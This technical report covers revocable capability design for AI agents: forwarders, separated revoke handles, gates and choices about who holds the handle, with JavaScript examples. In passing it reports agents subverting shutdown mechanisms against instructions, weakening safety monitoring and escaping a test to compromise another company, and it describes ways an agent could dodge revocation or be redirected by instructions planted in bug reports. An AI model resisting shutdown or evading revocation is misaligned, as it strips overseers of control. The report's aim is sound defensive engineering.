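# Designing revocation for capability-based agents: keeping the revoke handle separate from the agent's capability

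## What a capability is, and why withdrawing one takes a design

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its holder to use it. The resource may be a file, a database record, a network connection or a whole service. A program gets access by presenting the capability, without having to log in or prove its identity before each use. Revocation means ending that access after someone has granted it. This is awkward with capabilities because anyone who holds one can use it, and handing one over creates no means of getting it back.

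The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on how several programs could share one computer. In writing about AI, a model's "capabilities" are usually the things it can do, but in this report a capability is always a reference that a program holds. Which capabilities a program holds does not depend on how able it is, so even a ten-line script may hold a dangerous one.

### Naming a thing and being allowed to use it

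Two Unix commands that copy a file show what capabilities change. The comparison comes from Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

When a user runs `cp`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes it two file names as text. A file name doesn't grant access to the file, so `cp` has to open both files itself. Because the user could have named any file, the operating system has to give `cp` all of the user's access to the file system, even to copy one file.

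With `cat`, the shell opens both files before the program starts and passes it two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to entries in the operating system's table of open files. The program reads from one and writes to the other. On an ordinary Unix machine, `cat` still runs with all of the user's permissions, but it doesn't need them here. If the operating system withheld those permissions, `cat` would still work but `cp` would fail.

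A file descriptor is close to a capability because it both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A file path is not a capability, because any program can construct any path. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) applies the same test to programming languages. A C++ program can turn an arbitrary integer into a pointer and so reach memory it was never given access to. Java does not allow this conversion, so a Java program cannot make up a reference to an object.

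In an object-capability system, an object can affect another only by sending a message on a reference it holds. An object is any combination of code and stored state, from a small data structure to a running service. It can get a reference only by creating the thing referred to, receiving the reference from its own creator when it is created, or receiving it later in a message. The sender of that message must already hold references to both the recipient and the thing it is passing on. A reviewer can therefore trace which objects might ever reach a resource by following the existing connections. However, these rules don't let one object remove a reference from another.

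### Permission and authority

Permission is direct access to an object. Authority is every effect a program can cause, directly or through others. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with Alice, who may read a file, and Bob, who may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission.

Unix relies on the same gap when people change their passwords. An ordinary user has no permission to alter the password file but can run the `passwd` command, which has that permission and uses it only to change the user's own entry. The command could also delete the whole file, but as Habitat Chronicles points out, its code gives the user no way to make it do so, so the user does not gain that authority.

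*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "permission" to mean a unit of policy that allows a specific operation, whereas in the capability literature the word means a reference that a program holds.

The distinction matters for revocation because a program can keep a permission and lose the authority that came with it. If the object a reference points to stops doing anything useful, the holder can still send it messages, but they have no effect. The holder has then lost the authority without anyone removing the reference from its memory.

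### Why an owner cannot simply take a capability back

In most systems in daily use, the operating system or service keeps an access control list for each resource, recording who may do what with it. To revoke someone's access, the owner deletes that person's entry, and their next attempt to use the resource fails.

Computer scientists have often drawn access lists and capabilities as two views of one table, with a row for each program or user and a column for each resource. An access list is a column, and a set of capabilities is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, object that the table leaves out who may change the cells. In every access-list system they knew of, whoever has the owner's right to a resource can change its whole column. In capability systems, each program manages its own row. Once a program holds a capability, only that program can remove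 it, so even the resource's creator cannot take it back.

A plain capability also gives access that Miller and Shapiro describe as "unconditional, full, perpetual". Facts like these led some researchers to dismiss capabilities. In 2001, Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell wrote that where capabilities are unforgeable references, delegation is trivial and revocation infeasible. Miller and colleagues call the claim about revocation the Irrevocability Myth. They accept that nobody can revoke the capability itself, but argue that an owner can still end access by handing out a reference to a go-between and keeping a separate means of switching the go-between off.

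That answer is sound, but it requires the owner to set up the go-between before granting access. Once the owner has given out a direct reference to the resource, they can't make it revocable, and the remaining options are crude, such as destroying the resource. With an access list, by contrast, an owner who never planned for withdrawal can still delete an entry.

One problem with giving agents entries on an access list is that people work around such lists. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues describe a user who wants to pass on access to a file and must ask its owner to edit the list. If the owner is away, the user is likely to share a password instead. They compare this to a nightclub that admits anyone who gives a personal secret code. A member who tells a friend the code cannot later shut the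 friend out without changing the code, which means the member loses the old code too, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, and reserve "delegation" for access that the giver can revoke separately and that others can trace to the person using it.

Software agents strain lists further, because some of them exist for only a few seconds and every one would need an entry.

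Lists also have trouble with programs that act for two parties. Habitat Chronicles retells the story of a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to the billing file so it could charge customers. A customer told the compiler to write its output to that file. The system allowed this because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. With capabilities, the compiler would have used one reference for billing and another, supplied by the customer, for output. The customer could not have supplied a reference to the billing file without holding one.

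### The operator, the release agent and the release service

In this report, an agent is any program that acts for someone. This includes AI agents, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as software systems that perform tasks autonomously using data and algorithms, as well as simpler programs such as a nightly script with no AI in it.

Access is harder to control when the agent is a language model. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, while a language-model agent works out its steps as it goes, from text that mixes its user's instructions with whatever it has just read, some of which may come from strangers. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a proposal for applying capabilities to such agents, therefore lets the model choose an action, but the decision to allow it is made outside the model. Revocation must also happen outside the model. If the prompt tells the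 model not to publish anything, the model still has access and can ignore the instruction.

This report uses one example throughout. An operator responsible for getting a company's software to its customers gives a release agent a capability to publish software to production, the live servers that customers use. The release service does the publishing, and it is the target, the thing the capability finally reaches. An engineer on call for emergencies and a second agent that looks after the mobile app also publish through this service, each with separate access. The task is an ordinary one, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of a NIST project on agents, gives deploying code to production as an example of what agents do.

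Later the operator withdraws the release agent's access, perhaps because the company has frozen releases for a holiday, the agent has acted on an instruction that someone planted in a bug report, or the job is over. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies the last case in coding agents, which often keep access for a whole task when only one step needs it. In one test, two versions of a system received the same access at the same moments, but only one version withdrew the access when the step ended. Both completed the tasks equally well. Santos-Grueiro then staged ten attempts to reuse the expired access. The version that withdrew access refused all ten, and the other allowed all ten. The test doesn't measure how often an agent would try this unprompted, but it shows that leftover access still works and that withdrawing it didn't hurt performance on these tasks.

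### What the withdrawal has to achieve

Three requirements will serve to test every design that follows:

- The withdrawal works if the agent does nothing.
- The withdrawal works if the agent objects.
- The withdrawal leaves other people's access intact.

An agent may not respond because it has crashed, lost its network connection or got stuck in a long computation. If the operator can only withdraw access by asking the agent to delete its reference, the agent keeps its access until it reads the message and complies. A scheme that waits for the agent to acknowledge the withdrawal has the same weakness.

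Besides refusing, the release agent might object to revocation by keeping a spare copy of its reference, trying the same call forty times, or arguing that stopping halfway through a release will break the website. Bucci and colleagues warn that agents have gone to great lengths to complete their tasks, and that the threat of punishment, which barely restrains people, is unlikely to restrain agents. The agent may be right about the website, and the operator can then grant access again, but access should already be off while they discuss it.

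Revoking the release agent's access must not take away other people's, so the operator can't simply shut down the release service. That would also stop the engineer on call from publishing during an outage. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a subtler case, in which two parties have independently authorized the same remote worker program. If one party withdraws, deleting the worker would destroy the other's legitimate work, but leaving it alone could let it keep using the withdrawn authority under the other party's authorization. Whether to cut off programs to which the release agent itself has passed access is a separate question, and the operator may well want to.

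Measured against the three requirements, the obvious responses come out as follows.

| What the operator does | Works if the agent does nothing | Works if the agent objects | Others keep their access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to delete its reference | No | No | Yes |
| Changes a password that all publishers share | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shuts down the release service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deletes the agent's own entry from an access list | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody else uses its login |
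| Kills the agent's process | Yes, for that process | Only if no copy of the access exists elsewhere | Yes |

Access lists handle withdrawal well. A capability design has to match them on this while still letting a holder pass on narrow access without asking an administrator, which lists don't allow.

### Ending access, stopping the program, undoing the damage

Killing the process may be right in an emergency, but it is different from ending access. Suppose the release agent schedules a release for two in the morning and the operator kills the agent at midnight. The software still goes out at two because the schedule is stored in the release service. Zhu and Wang describe a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the original token (the digital credential the agent used) and sees the local process exit. Even after all three, a remote worker can still carry out the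 job because a queue had already accepted a message. The operator may also want to end the agent's ability to publish while letting it keep running to finish the release notes.

Ending an agent's access also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A faulty version that went live at noon stays live after the operator withdraws the agent's access at one. Restoring the old version requires publishing access, so if the release agent is the only party able to publish, the operator should arrange a substitute before cutting it off. Some effects cannot be reversed at all. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access to a data source blocks future reads but cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient.

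The hard cases are those in which the release service has accepted a request but not yet acted on it. Revoking the agent's credential does not by itself cancel that request, as Zhou and Zhang also observe. Stopping it requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out.

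## Building a reference that can be revoked

To make the release agent's access revocable, the operator creates two linked objects instead of giving the agent a direct reference to the release service. The operator gives the agent a forwarder, which passes messages to the service, and keeps a revoke handle, which stops the forwarding. Capability programmers call this the caretaker pattern.

### The pair in code

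The whole construction fits in ten lines of JavaScript:

```js
function makeRevocable(target) {
  const forwarder = Object.freeze({
    publish(version) {
      if (target === null) throw new Error("revoked");
      return target.publish(version);
    }
  });
  const revokeHandle = Object.freeze({ revoke() { target = null; } });
  return [forwarder, revokeHandle];
}
```

The operator's program calls this function before it starts the agent:

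```js
const [agentPublisher, revokeHandle] = makeRevocable(releaseService);
releaseAgent.start(agentPublisher);
```

`makeRevocable` receives a direct reference to the release service in the variable `target`. The forwarder and the revoke handle it creates share that variable, and no code outside the function can read it. The forwarder uses `target` to reach the service, while the revoke handle can only clear it. `Object.freeze` stops anyone who holds the forwarder from replacing its `publish` method for everyone else who holds it.

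The agent calls `agentPublisher.publish("4.2")` just as it would call the service itself. This forwarder has only one method, so the agent can't delete old releases even if the service supports that. Miller and Shapiro give a more general version in E, a programming language built around object capabilities. Their forwarder passes on any message with its arguments, so programmers can reuse the same few lines for every service, but it doesn't limit which of the service's methods the agent can call.

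The engineer on call and the mobile app's agent each need their own pair. If they shared the release agent's forwarder, revoking it would cut off all three. *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) considers a single go-between that serves several callers and treats them differently. It would have to tell its callers apart and track what each may do, which amounts to rebuilding the system's access control inside one program.

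### Before, during and after

Suppose the operator revokes the agent's access between two releases.

1. **Before.** The agent sends `publish("4.2")` to the forwarder. `target` still refers to the service, so the forwarder sends the service the same message. The service publishes version 4.2 and returns a receipt, and the forwarder returns the receipt to the agent.
2. **During.** The operator calls `revokeHandle.revoke()`, which sets `target` to `null`. Nothing goes to the agent or to the service.
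3. **After.** The agent sends `publish("4.3")`. The forwarder finds `target` empty and returns an error. The service receives nothing.

Because step 2 sends the agent no message, it works on an agent that has crashed or hung. In *Delegation technologies*, a mailing-list exchange (Karp and Rice, 2026), Karp says that delegation, unlike revocation, needs communication between the giver and the receiver. After revocation, the agent's calls return errors however often it retries. If it has passed its access to a helper program, the helper gets errors too, because the agent only had the forwarder to pass on. The engineer's pair keeps working because it has its own `target` variable.

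Revocation doesn't recall a message that has already reached the service. JavaScript runs the check and the call that follows without interruption, so a revocation comes either before both or after both. In a program with several threads, a revocation can happen between the check and the call. One thread checks that `target` is not empty, a second thread empties it, and the first then crashes or sends a message that should have been blocked. Such a program needs a lock that covers both the check and the call.

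### Three conditions on the access graph

The code does its job only if the agent has no other way to the service. To check this, a designer can draw the access graph, with a dot for every object and an arrow from each object to everything it holds a reference to. Revocation is certain to work if three conditions hold:

- Every path from the agent to the release service runs through the forwarder.
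- No path runs from the agent to the revoke handle.
- No reply gives the agent a reference to the release service or to the revoke handle.

Revoking removes the arrow from the forwarder to the service. Every path from the agent to the service used that arrow, so none is left. The objects the agent can still reach form a set whose members can send messages only to other members, and those messages can carry only references to members. Any object they create also starts with references only to members. Nothing that happens inside the set can therefore bring the service back into it. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2011) states this principle as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

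The release agent could regain access to the service only if someone outside the set sent it a reference. The operator might do this by making a new grant. The mobile app's agent could do it if it knew the release agent and had a direct reference to the service. The service could also do it if the release agent had once given it a callback, an object for the service to notify when a release finishes. The service would still hold that callback after revocation and could send it a reference to anything, so a "reply" has to include every message the service sends back, at any time.

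The table shows what goes wrong when a design drops one of the conditions.

| Condition dropped | Example | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every path to the service runs through the forwarder | The program that starts the agent also passes it a settings object containing a direct reference to the service | Withdrawal works if the agent objects: it publishes through the direct reference |
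| No path leads to the revoke handle | The operator passes the agent both halves of the pair | If the handle can also restore access, withdrawal works if the agent objects: it switches itself back on. If the handle can only revoke, others keep their access: the agent can cut off anyone who shares its forwarder |
| No reply hands over the service or the handle | `publish` returns the service itself so that programmers can chain calls | Withdrawal works if the agent objects: it saves the reply and uses it later |

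If the agent holds the only copy of the revoke handle, the remaining requirement also fails, because the operator can't withdraw anything until the agent acts.

In the programming language Rust, the `upgrade` operation gives a reply that hands over the target. A Rust program can hold a "weak" pointer to an object, which doesn't keep the object in existence, so the owner could destroy the object and leave the pointer useless. But to use the object, the program has to call `upgrade`, which returns a full reference. *safeL4* (2026), a design for an operating-system kernel in Rust, points out that a program can hold this full reference indefinitely and so prevent revocation. The design lets only the kernel's own code reach the underlying object, and other programs have to ask the kernel to call the object's methods for them.

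A reviewer can check the conditions by considering each way the agent could have obtained a reference. An agent can create the object itself, receive the reference from its own creator, or receive it in a later message. Miller adds a fourth possibility, that the agent may already hold the reference when the analysis begins. The release service existed before the agent, so the agent didn't create it. The reviewer therefore checks the agent's starting environment, whatever the program that launched it passed in, and every message it has received since. Variables shared across the whole program defeat this check, because one object can store a reference in a shared variable and another can read it without any message passing between them. Miller excludes Java and Smalltalk from the object-capability languages for this reason.

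Graph analysis alone also overstates the risk from the forwarder, because the forwarder holds a reference to the service and a graph can't show that it will never hand that reference over. Miller therefore recommends relying on the graph alone for objects whose behaviour the designer can't vouch for, such as the agent, and reading the code of the few objects the designer relies on, such as the forwarder. The service belongs in the second group too, because the simple forwarder is safe only if the service never gives out a reference to itself. If the designer can't be sure of that, they can use a membrane instead, which wraps every reference that passes through it.

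The forwarder's code can be checked by formal proof as well as by reading. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) wrote general specifications of the caretaker and membrane patterns and checked their results with the proof assistant Coq. Such a proof covers the pattern and the client code verified with it, but it doesn't show whether someone left a direct reference in the agent's settings.

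### Redell's version of 1974

Later writers credit the caretaker to David Redell's doctoral thesis at Berkeley, but Redell describes it there as a standard "escape hatch" in most protection systems. He finds two faults with it. In the systems he was describing, the caretaker was a separate protected program, so calling it to read one word of memory would take far more work than the read itself. Programs also had to use the caretaker differently from the object it guarded. A program that had stored a value in memory with an ordinary instruction would have to call another program instead, so its author had to know whether the access was revocable.

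Redell's own first remedy is closer to the forwarder and revoke handle. The grantor creates a tiny piece of memory, called a link segment, and puts a capability for the real object in it. The recipient gets an "indirect" capability that points to the link. The grantor keeps a more powerful capability for the same link, and can use it later to weaken the stored capability or destroy the link. Whenever the recipient uses the indirect capability, the system follows the link to the real object automatically, without running a separate program.

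The indirect type closes a hole that Redell found in the simpler design. If the recipient held an ordinary capability for the link segment, it could read the stored capability out of the segment. It would then have direct access, and destroying the link would not revoke that access. This is the problem the third condition addresses, and Redell identified it 29 years before Miller and Shapiro published their code. With the indirect type, the system uses the stored capability on the recipient's behalf but never returns it.

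Redell also considered a separate "revoker" capability, which its holder could pass to someone else. An owner could give one to a debt collector to cut off a customer who didn't pay, and could later disable the collector's revoker. In the thesis, Redell instead chose a scheme in which revoking a capability also revokes every capability derived from it, because it was simpler and took fewer resources to build. Redell admitted that the choice was not clear-cut and that anyone who needed to revoke the power to revoke might choose separate revokers.

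### Does this count as revocation?

*A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control* (Chander, Mitchell and Dean, 2001) called revocation infeasible 27 years after Redell's work, but the two sides counted different things as revocation. Miller remarks that, as far as he knew, nobody who called revocation impossible had pointed to a flaw in Redell's reasoning.

The release agent could publish on Monday and can't on Tuesday, so the operator has revoked its authority to publish, which is what the operator cares about. The agent's permissions haven't changed, because it only ever had permission to use the forwarder and still has it. Miller and Shapiro say that the 2001 analysis missed the forwarder's effect because it looked only at permissions.

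The objection does hold if capabilities are like door keys, as they are commonly pictured. Suppose the release service is a room and the operator gives the agent a copy of the key. The operator can then revoke the agent's access only by changing the lock, which also shuts out the engineer on call. To keep control, the operator would prefer to give the agent a key to a go-between that opens the room on request. But the go-between would have to accept the agent's key, as a door does, and hold a key to the room, as a person does, and nothing in this picture can do both. Object-capability systems allow a go-between because any object can both receive messages and hold references. Miller and colleagues call this property composability and say that revocable forwarders can't be built without it.

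Keys also differ from object references in how they can be passed on. Anyone can give a copy of a key to anyone, but an object can pass a reference only to something it already has a reference to. This restriction supports the reachability argument above, because if something unconnected to the agent could give it a key, tracing the arrows would prove nothing about what the agent could reach. Miller and colleagues also connect the restriction with keeping programs confined. In their reading, the 2001 paper's model of "capabilities as references" let programs pass capabilities without restriction, so it was a model of keys, and the paper had no model of object capabilities.

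The reply is convincing for object-capability systems, because a short program can end access without the holder's help, which disproves the claim that nobody can. But some systems in use do resemble keys, so the dispute is not only about words. Miller and colleagues give the example of SPKI, in which a signed certificate grants access and its holder can copy it to anyone. SPKI permits a go-between that accepts one certificate and uses another, but in 2003 they had not heard of anyone building one.

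Forwarders also make it harder to audit access by looking at permissions. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed that a security officer investigating an incident should get a list of everyone with access to the object concerned. Miller and Shapiro point out that such a list would omit anyone whose access runs through a forwarder. A list for the release service would show three forwarders and no agents, so an operator who uses forwarders should record who received each one.

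John Mitchell, one of the three who made the 2001 claim, later tested several patterns of this kind with Stefan. In *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, they used an automatic verification tool, which found weaknesses that earlier researchers had already reported. Stefan and Mitchell then wrote repaired versions and verified them.

### Working versions in four languages

Programmers rarely need to write the pair from scratch. Each version below gives the creator a forwarder and a means of revoking it, but their differences affect the three conditions.

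| Version | What the creator receives | Can it restore access? | Does it wrap references in replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, Miller and Shapiro | A list holding a caretaker and a revoker | No | No |
| E, Miller | A list holding a caretaker and a gate | Yes | No |
| JavaScript, `Proxy.revocable` | One object holding `proxy` and `revoke` | No | No |
| Scala, `ocaps` | A `Revocable` holding the wrapped capability and a revoker | No | Only if the programmer writes it to |
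| Haskell, `makeRevocable` | A pair holding the wrapped capability and a revoke action | No | Yes |

JavaScript has this pattern built in. According to MDN's *Proxy.revocable()*, the function returns a plain object with two properties, the forwarder and the function that revokes it. Passing the whole object to the agent also gives it the revoke handle, so it is safer to separate the two properties on the line that creates the object.

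There is a less obvious trap in how a JavaScript proxy forwards. By default, when the agent reads `proxy.publish`, the proxy returns the service's own function, unwrapped. The agent can save it:

```js
const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable({ publish: v => sendLive(v) }, {});
const saved = proxy.publish;
revoke();
saved("4.3");   // still publishes
```

After `revoke()`, reading `proxy.publish` again throws an error, but `saved` refers directly to the function, so calling it bypasses the proxy. The hand-written forwarder at the start of this section avoids the problem because the check is inside its `publish` method, so it still runs when an agent calls a saved reference to that method.

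With `ocaps`, a Scala library described in Terse Systems' *Managing Capabilities*, the programmer writes a wrapper with the same methods as the original object, or has a macro generate one. The wrapper receives a small function that fetches the original object, rather than the object itself, and has to call that function each time it forwards a message. If the programmer writes a wrapper that calls the function once and stores the result, it will keep working after revocation. The library can also combine several revokers into one, so an operator could withdraw an agent's access to the release service, the build server and the error log in a single call.

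Terse Systems shows how to make a capability revoke itself after a number of uses or at a deadline. This would suit an agent used for only one release. The published sample for limiting uses needs correcting before anyone copies it, because it accepts a number of permitted calls but always starts its counter at one. It therefore allows only one call, whatever number the programmer gives.

The Haskell version belongs to a library for Cap'n Proto, a protocol that lets programs call objects on other machines. Hackage's *Capnp.Rpc.Revoke* specifies that `makeRevocable` also wraps any object that a method call returns, which makes the wrapper a membrane. If `publish` returned an object for managing the new release, revocation would cut off that object too. The revoke action is a memory transaction, which Haskell can combine with others so that either all of them take effect or none do. An operator's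 program could therefore revoke the agent's access and update its own in-memory records to show the revocation in one step.

### Ending access for good, or switching it off

Miller and Shapiro's revoker works only once, because it empties the `target` variable and nothing can fill it again. Miller's later version replaces the revoker with a "gate" that has two methods, `enable` and `disable`. These methods set a separate Boolean variable, which the caretaker checks before forwarding.

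A gate suits the holiday freeze. The operator disables publishing on 23 December and enables it on 2 January, and the agent can then use the same reference without being reconfigured. A gate is a poor choice after an agent has acted on a planted instruction, because the agent may already have passed its forwarder to programs the operator doesn't know about, and enabling the gate would restore access for all of them.

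One-way revocation is also easier to check. Once the revoker has emptied the variable, the graph no longer has an arrow from the forwarder to the service, which is enough to show that the agent is cut off. With a gate, the arrow remains and the agent is blocked only while a variable stays false, so the security argument must cover everything that can reach the gate for as long as the forwarder exists. One-way revocation can also free memory. According to MDN, revoking a JavaScript proxy detaches it from its target, so the system can reclaim the target's memory if nothing else refers to it, even while someone still holds the proxy.

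One-way revocation is the better default, with a new forwarder and revoker for each grant. An operator who also needs to pause the agent can put a gated forwarder in front of a permanently revocable one, since a forwarder can target another forwarder. The operator then closes the gate to pause the agent and uses the revoker when the job is over or something has gone wrong. Redell's link segments also let the grantor withdraw part of the access by weakening the stored capability without removing it. The release agent might then lose the power to publish but still be able to ask which version is live.

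Some languages can enforce one-way revocation before a program runs. *Typestate via Revocable Capabilities* (2025) describes an experimental Scala compiler that treats a revoked capability as permanently unavailable and rejects code that tries to use it afterwards. This helps when the point of revocation is visible in the code, as with a file that a program opens and later closes, but not when an operator decides to revoke a capability while the agent is running, for reasons that couldn't have been written into its code.

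### The cost of going through a forwarder

Every message now takes an extra step. For a release that takes several minutes, one more function call makes no noticeable difference. The delay matters where programs reach memory through capabilities millions of times a second, and it grows when each holder who passes access on adds another forwarder to the chain. Karger suggested that hardware could store where a chain ends and go straight there next time, and Miller and colleagues report that the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS use this technique. The shortcut bypasses the forwarder, so revocation has to erase it. Redell noted this problem in 1974. With link segments, any instruction that wrote to memory might be changing a link, so the hardware would have to treat each write as a possible revocation.

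Across a network, the drawback of a forwarder depends on where it runs, and Miller compares two places. If the forwarder runs on the operator's machine, revoking is a local action that can't get lost, but every message from the agent to the service has to pass through that machine. If it runs on the service's machine, messages take the direct route, but the operator's instruction to revoke has to cross the network, and the agent keeps its access if the connection fails at that moment. Losing a message that grants access is less harmful, because the agent simply doesn't get the access.

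Miller's remedy is a gate that works like a dead man's switch. The gate disables itself when the service's machine has received nothing from the operator's machine for a set time, so the agent can keep its access for no longer than that after contact is lost. A gate suits this case because the operator can enable it again once the connection returns. A drawback is that a long network fault on the operator's side stops legitimate releases.

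A single forwarder is not enough when several machines check access separately. *SADRA* (2026), an access-control design for data centres that pool memory and processors across machines, notes that a revoked capability may keep working at any checkpoint the revocation hasn't yet reached. It therefore puts the final check on the machine that controls the resource, which refuses the request whether or not the revocation has reached the others.

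## Deciding who holds the revoke handle

A revocable reference gives the operator a second object to look after, the revoke handle. Whoever holds it can end the release agent's access at any time, even when the company badly needs a release. If everyone loses the handle, the access becomes permanent in practice. The handle is itself a capability, so its holder can misuse it or pass it on.

### Three places where the agent can reach it

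The simplest mistake is to put a `revoke` method on the forwarder, next to `publish`. The agent, or any helper program that has the forwarder, could then call `revoke` by accident or because someone planted an instruction in a bug report. Anyone who stands in for the operator as revoker would also get the power to publish. If the forwarder also has an `enable` method, the agent can undo a revocation by calling it.

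The solution is to keep the forwarder and the revoke handle as separate objects. In the mailing-list thread with Karp and Rice, Chris Hibbert says this is a hassle when the library doesn't provide it, which gives programmers a reason to combine the two.

A second mistake is to protect the handle with a secret that the agent also knows. Suppose the release service uses one administrator password for both publishing and changing access. The agent can use that password to restore its access, and changing the password locks out the operator too, as with the nightclub's secret code. Two parties who manage OAuth tokens (a common kind of web credential) through one shared account have the same problem.

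A separate secret is better, provided the agent never sees it. Bucci and colleagues doubt that language-model agents can keep secrets, since a clever enough prompt might get an agent to reveal its key. Their draft includes Alan Karp's proposal for an "Agent Policy Enforcer", a program with no AI in it that holds secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. This program could also hold the revoke handle, as long as none of the requests it accepts from the agent can reach the handle.

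The third mistake is to run the revocation program on a machine the agent administers. The agent can then stop the program, change its settings or block its network traffic. It might do this without trying to keep its access, for instance while clearing out processes that look unused.

The release agent can also evade revocation if the software it publishes to production includes the revocation program, because it can publish a version that ignores revocations. The operator therefore needs a separate way to update that program. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own software, has a suitable rule that whoever writes a change can't also authorize it. An agent may edit a build file, but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash, a fingerprint of the exact bytes the human read, so any later edit cancels the approval.

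There is evidence that models will interfere with a stop mechanism they can reach. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models mid-task that their environment was about to shut down. In more than 100,000 trials, several models subverted the shutdown mechanism so they could finish the task. Even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, they subverted it up to 97% of the time. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

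A stop mechanism can also fail when nothing resists it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancel and timeout controls of six agent frameworks, the software that runs a model's tool calls. The tests used small fixed programs with no AI model, and none of the frameworks reliably prevented actions after a stop. Five of them let a person approve an action before it happened, but in all five a second action could go ahead while the first was waiting for approval. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through. The forwarder that the handle controls belongs there too.

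### Lending the handle without giving it away

The operator will sometimes want someone else to be able to revoke. Handing over the handle itself would work, but the operator couldn't take it back or tell who had used it. The forwarder pattern solves this too:

```js
function lendHandle(handle, holder, log) {
  let target = handle;
  const lent = Object.freeze({
    revoke(reason) {
      if (target === null) throw new Error("no longer a holder");
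      target.revoke();
      log(holder, reason);
    }
  });
  const takeBack = Object.freeze({ revoke() { target = null; } });
  return [lent, takeBack];
}
```

The operator gives `lent` to the engineer on call and keeps `takeBack`. When the engineer's shift ends, the operator calls `takeBack.revoke()`, which ends the engineer's power to revoke but doesn't affect the agent. Each holder gets a separate `lent` object, so the log shows who revoked and why. The code revokes before it writes to the log, so the agent loses access even if the disk is full and the write fails.

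A more ordinary danger is that the operator loses the handle. In the example code, the handle exists only as a variable in the operator's program. If that program crashes while the forwarder is running on another machine, the handle is lost and the agent keeps its access. The operator should store the handle somewhere that survives a restart, or lend a copy to a second holder before starting the agent.

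The power to restore access needs tighter control than the power to withdraw it. With a gate, the operator can lend `disable` on its own and keep `enable`. If the holder of `disable` withdraws access by mistake, the operator can restore it without setting up a new grant.

### Comparing the holders

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes two opposite ways a stop can fail: nobody uses it when they should, or somebody uses it when they shouldn't. The choice of who holds the revoke handle affects both.

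| Holder | Speed | Risk of loss | Risk of wrongful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Minutes, or hours at night | High if one person or program has the only handle | Low, because the operator knows what the agent is for |
| Supervising service | Well under a second once it detects a problem | Low while the service is running | False alarms; an intruder could cut off every agent it supervises |
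| Resource owner, here the team that runs the release service | Quick, with no outside network to cross | Low | Moderate, because the team may not know why a release matters |
| Several parties, each able to revoke | As fast as the first to act | Lowest, if they fail independently | Highest, because any one of them can be wrong |

**The operator** is the best-informed person to hold the revoke handle, but also the least available. A dead man's switch, which ends access when a timer runs out, covers the case where the operator's connection fails, and Rice suggests that it makes explicit revocation unnecessary. Karp replies that it isn't enough, because the person who granted access may want to end it sooner. For example, an operator who sees a bad release going out shouldn't have to wait an hour for the timer.

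**A supervising service** watches the agent's requests and revokes its capability when a request breaks a rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA Sentry, which monitors agents from outside the machine they run on and, according to NVIDIA, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. The system in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) checks a kill switch every time an agent asks to act, so a revocation takes effect on the next action. Every request waits for that check, so it has to be fast. The paper adds that operators hesitate to use a slow switch.

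The supervisor should not be a language model that reads the same bug reports as the agent, because an instruction planted in a report could mislead both. A single supervisor for the whole company also concentrates power. In the mailing-list thread, John Carlson raises the same concern about a single switch for a group of capabilities and suggests several smaller groups instead.

**The resource owner** can stop a troublesome agent without knowing whose it is. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. If OpenAI had been the only one able to stop the agents, nobody would have known to ask it to do so.

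An owner who can't tell users apart may have to cut off more of them than necessary. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The release service avoids this problem if each publisher has its own forwarder and the team holds a separate revoke handle for each forwarder.

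Existing law gives little guidance on who should hold the power to stop an agent. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The operator therefore has to write down who may revoke access, on what evidence, and who may restore it.

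### How much a second holder helps

Suppose the operator and the engineer on call each hold a handle, and each is reachable 99% of the time. If their absences are independent, the chance that neither can be reached is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Over a year, nobody would be able to revoke for about 53 minutes, compared with about 88 hours with only one holder.

Each holder may also revoke wrongly because of a false alarm, a stolen login or a grudge. This example assumes a 2% chance of that per holder per year. With *n* holders who can each act alone, the chance that none is reachable is 0.01ⁿ, and the chance of at least one wrongful revocation in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The table also shows the results when two holders must agree.

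| Who can revoke | Chance that revocation is unavailable | Chance of wrongful revocation in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 5.88% |
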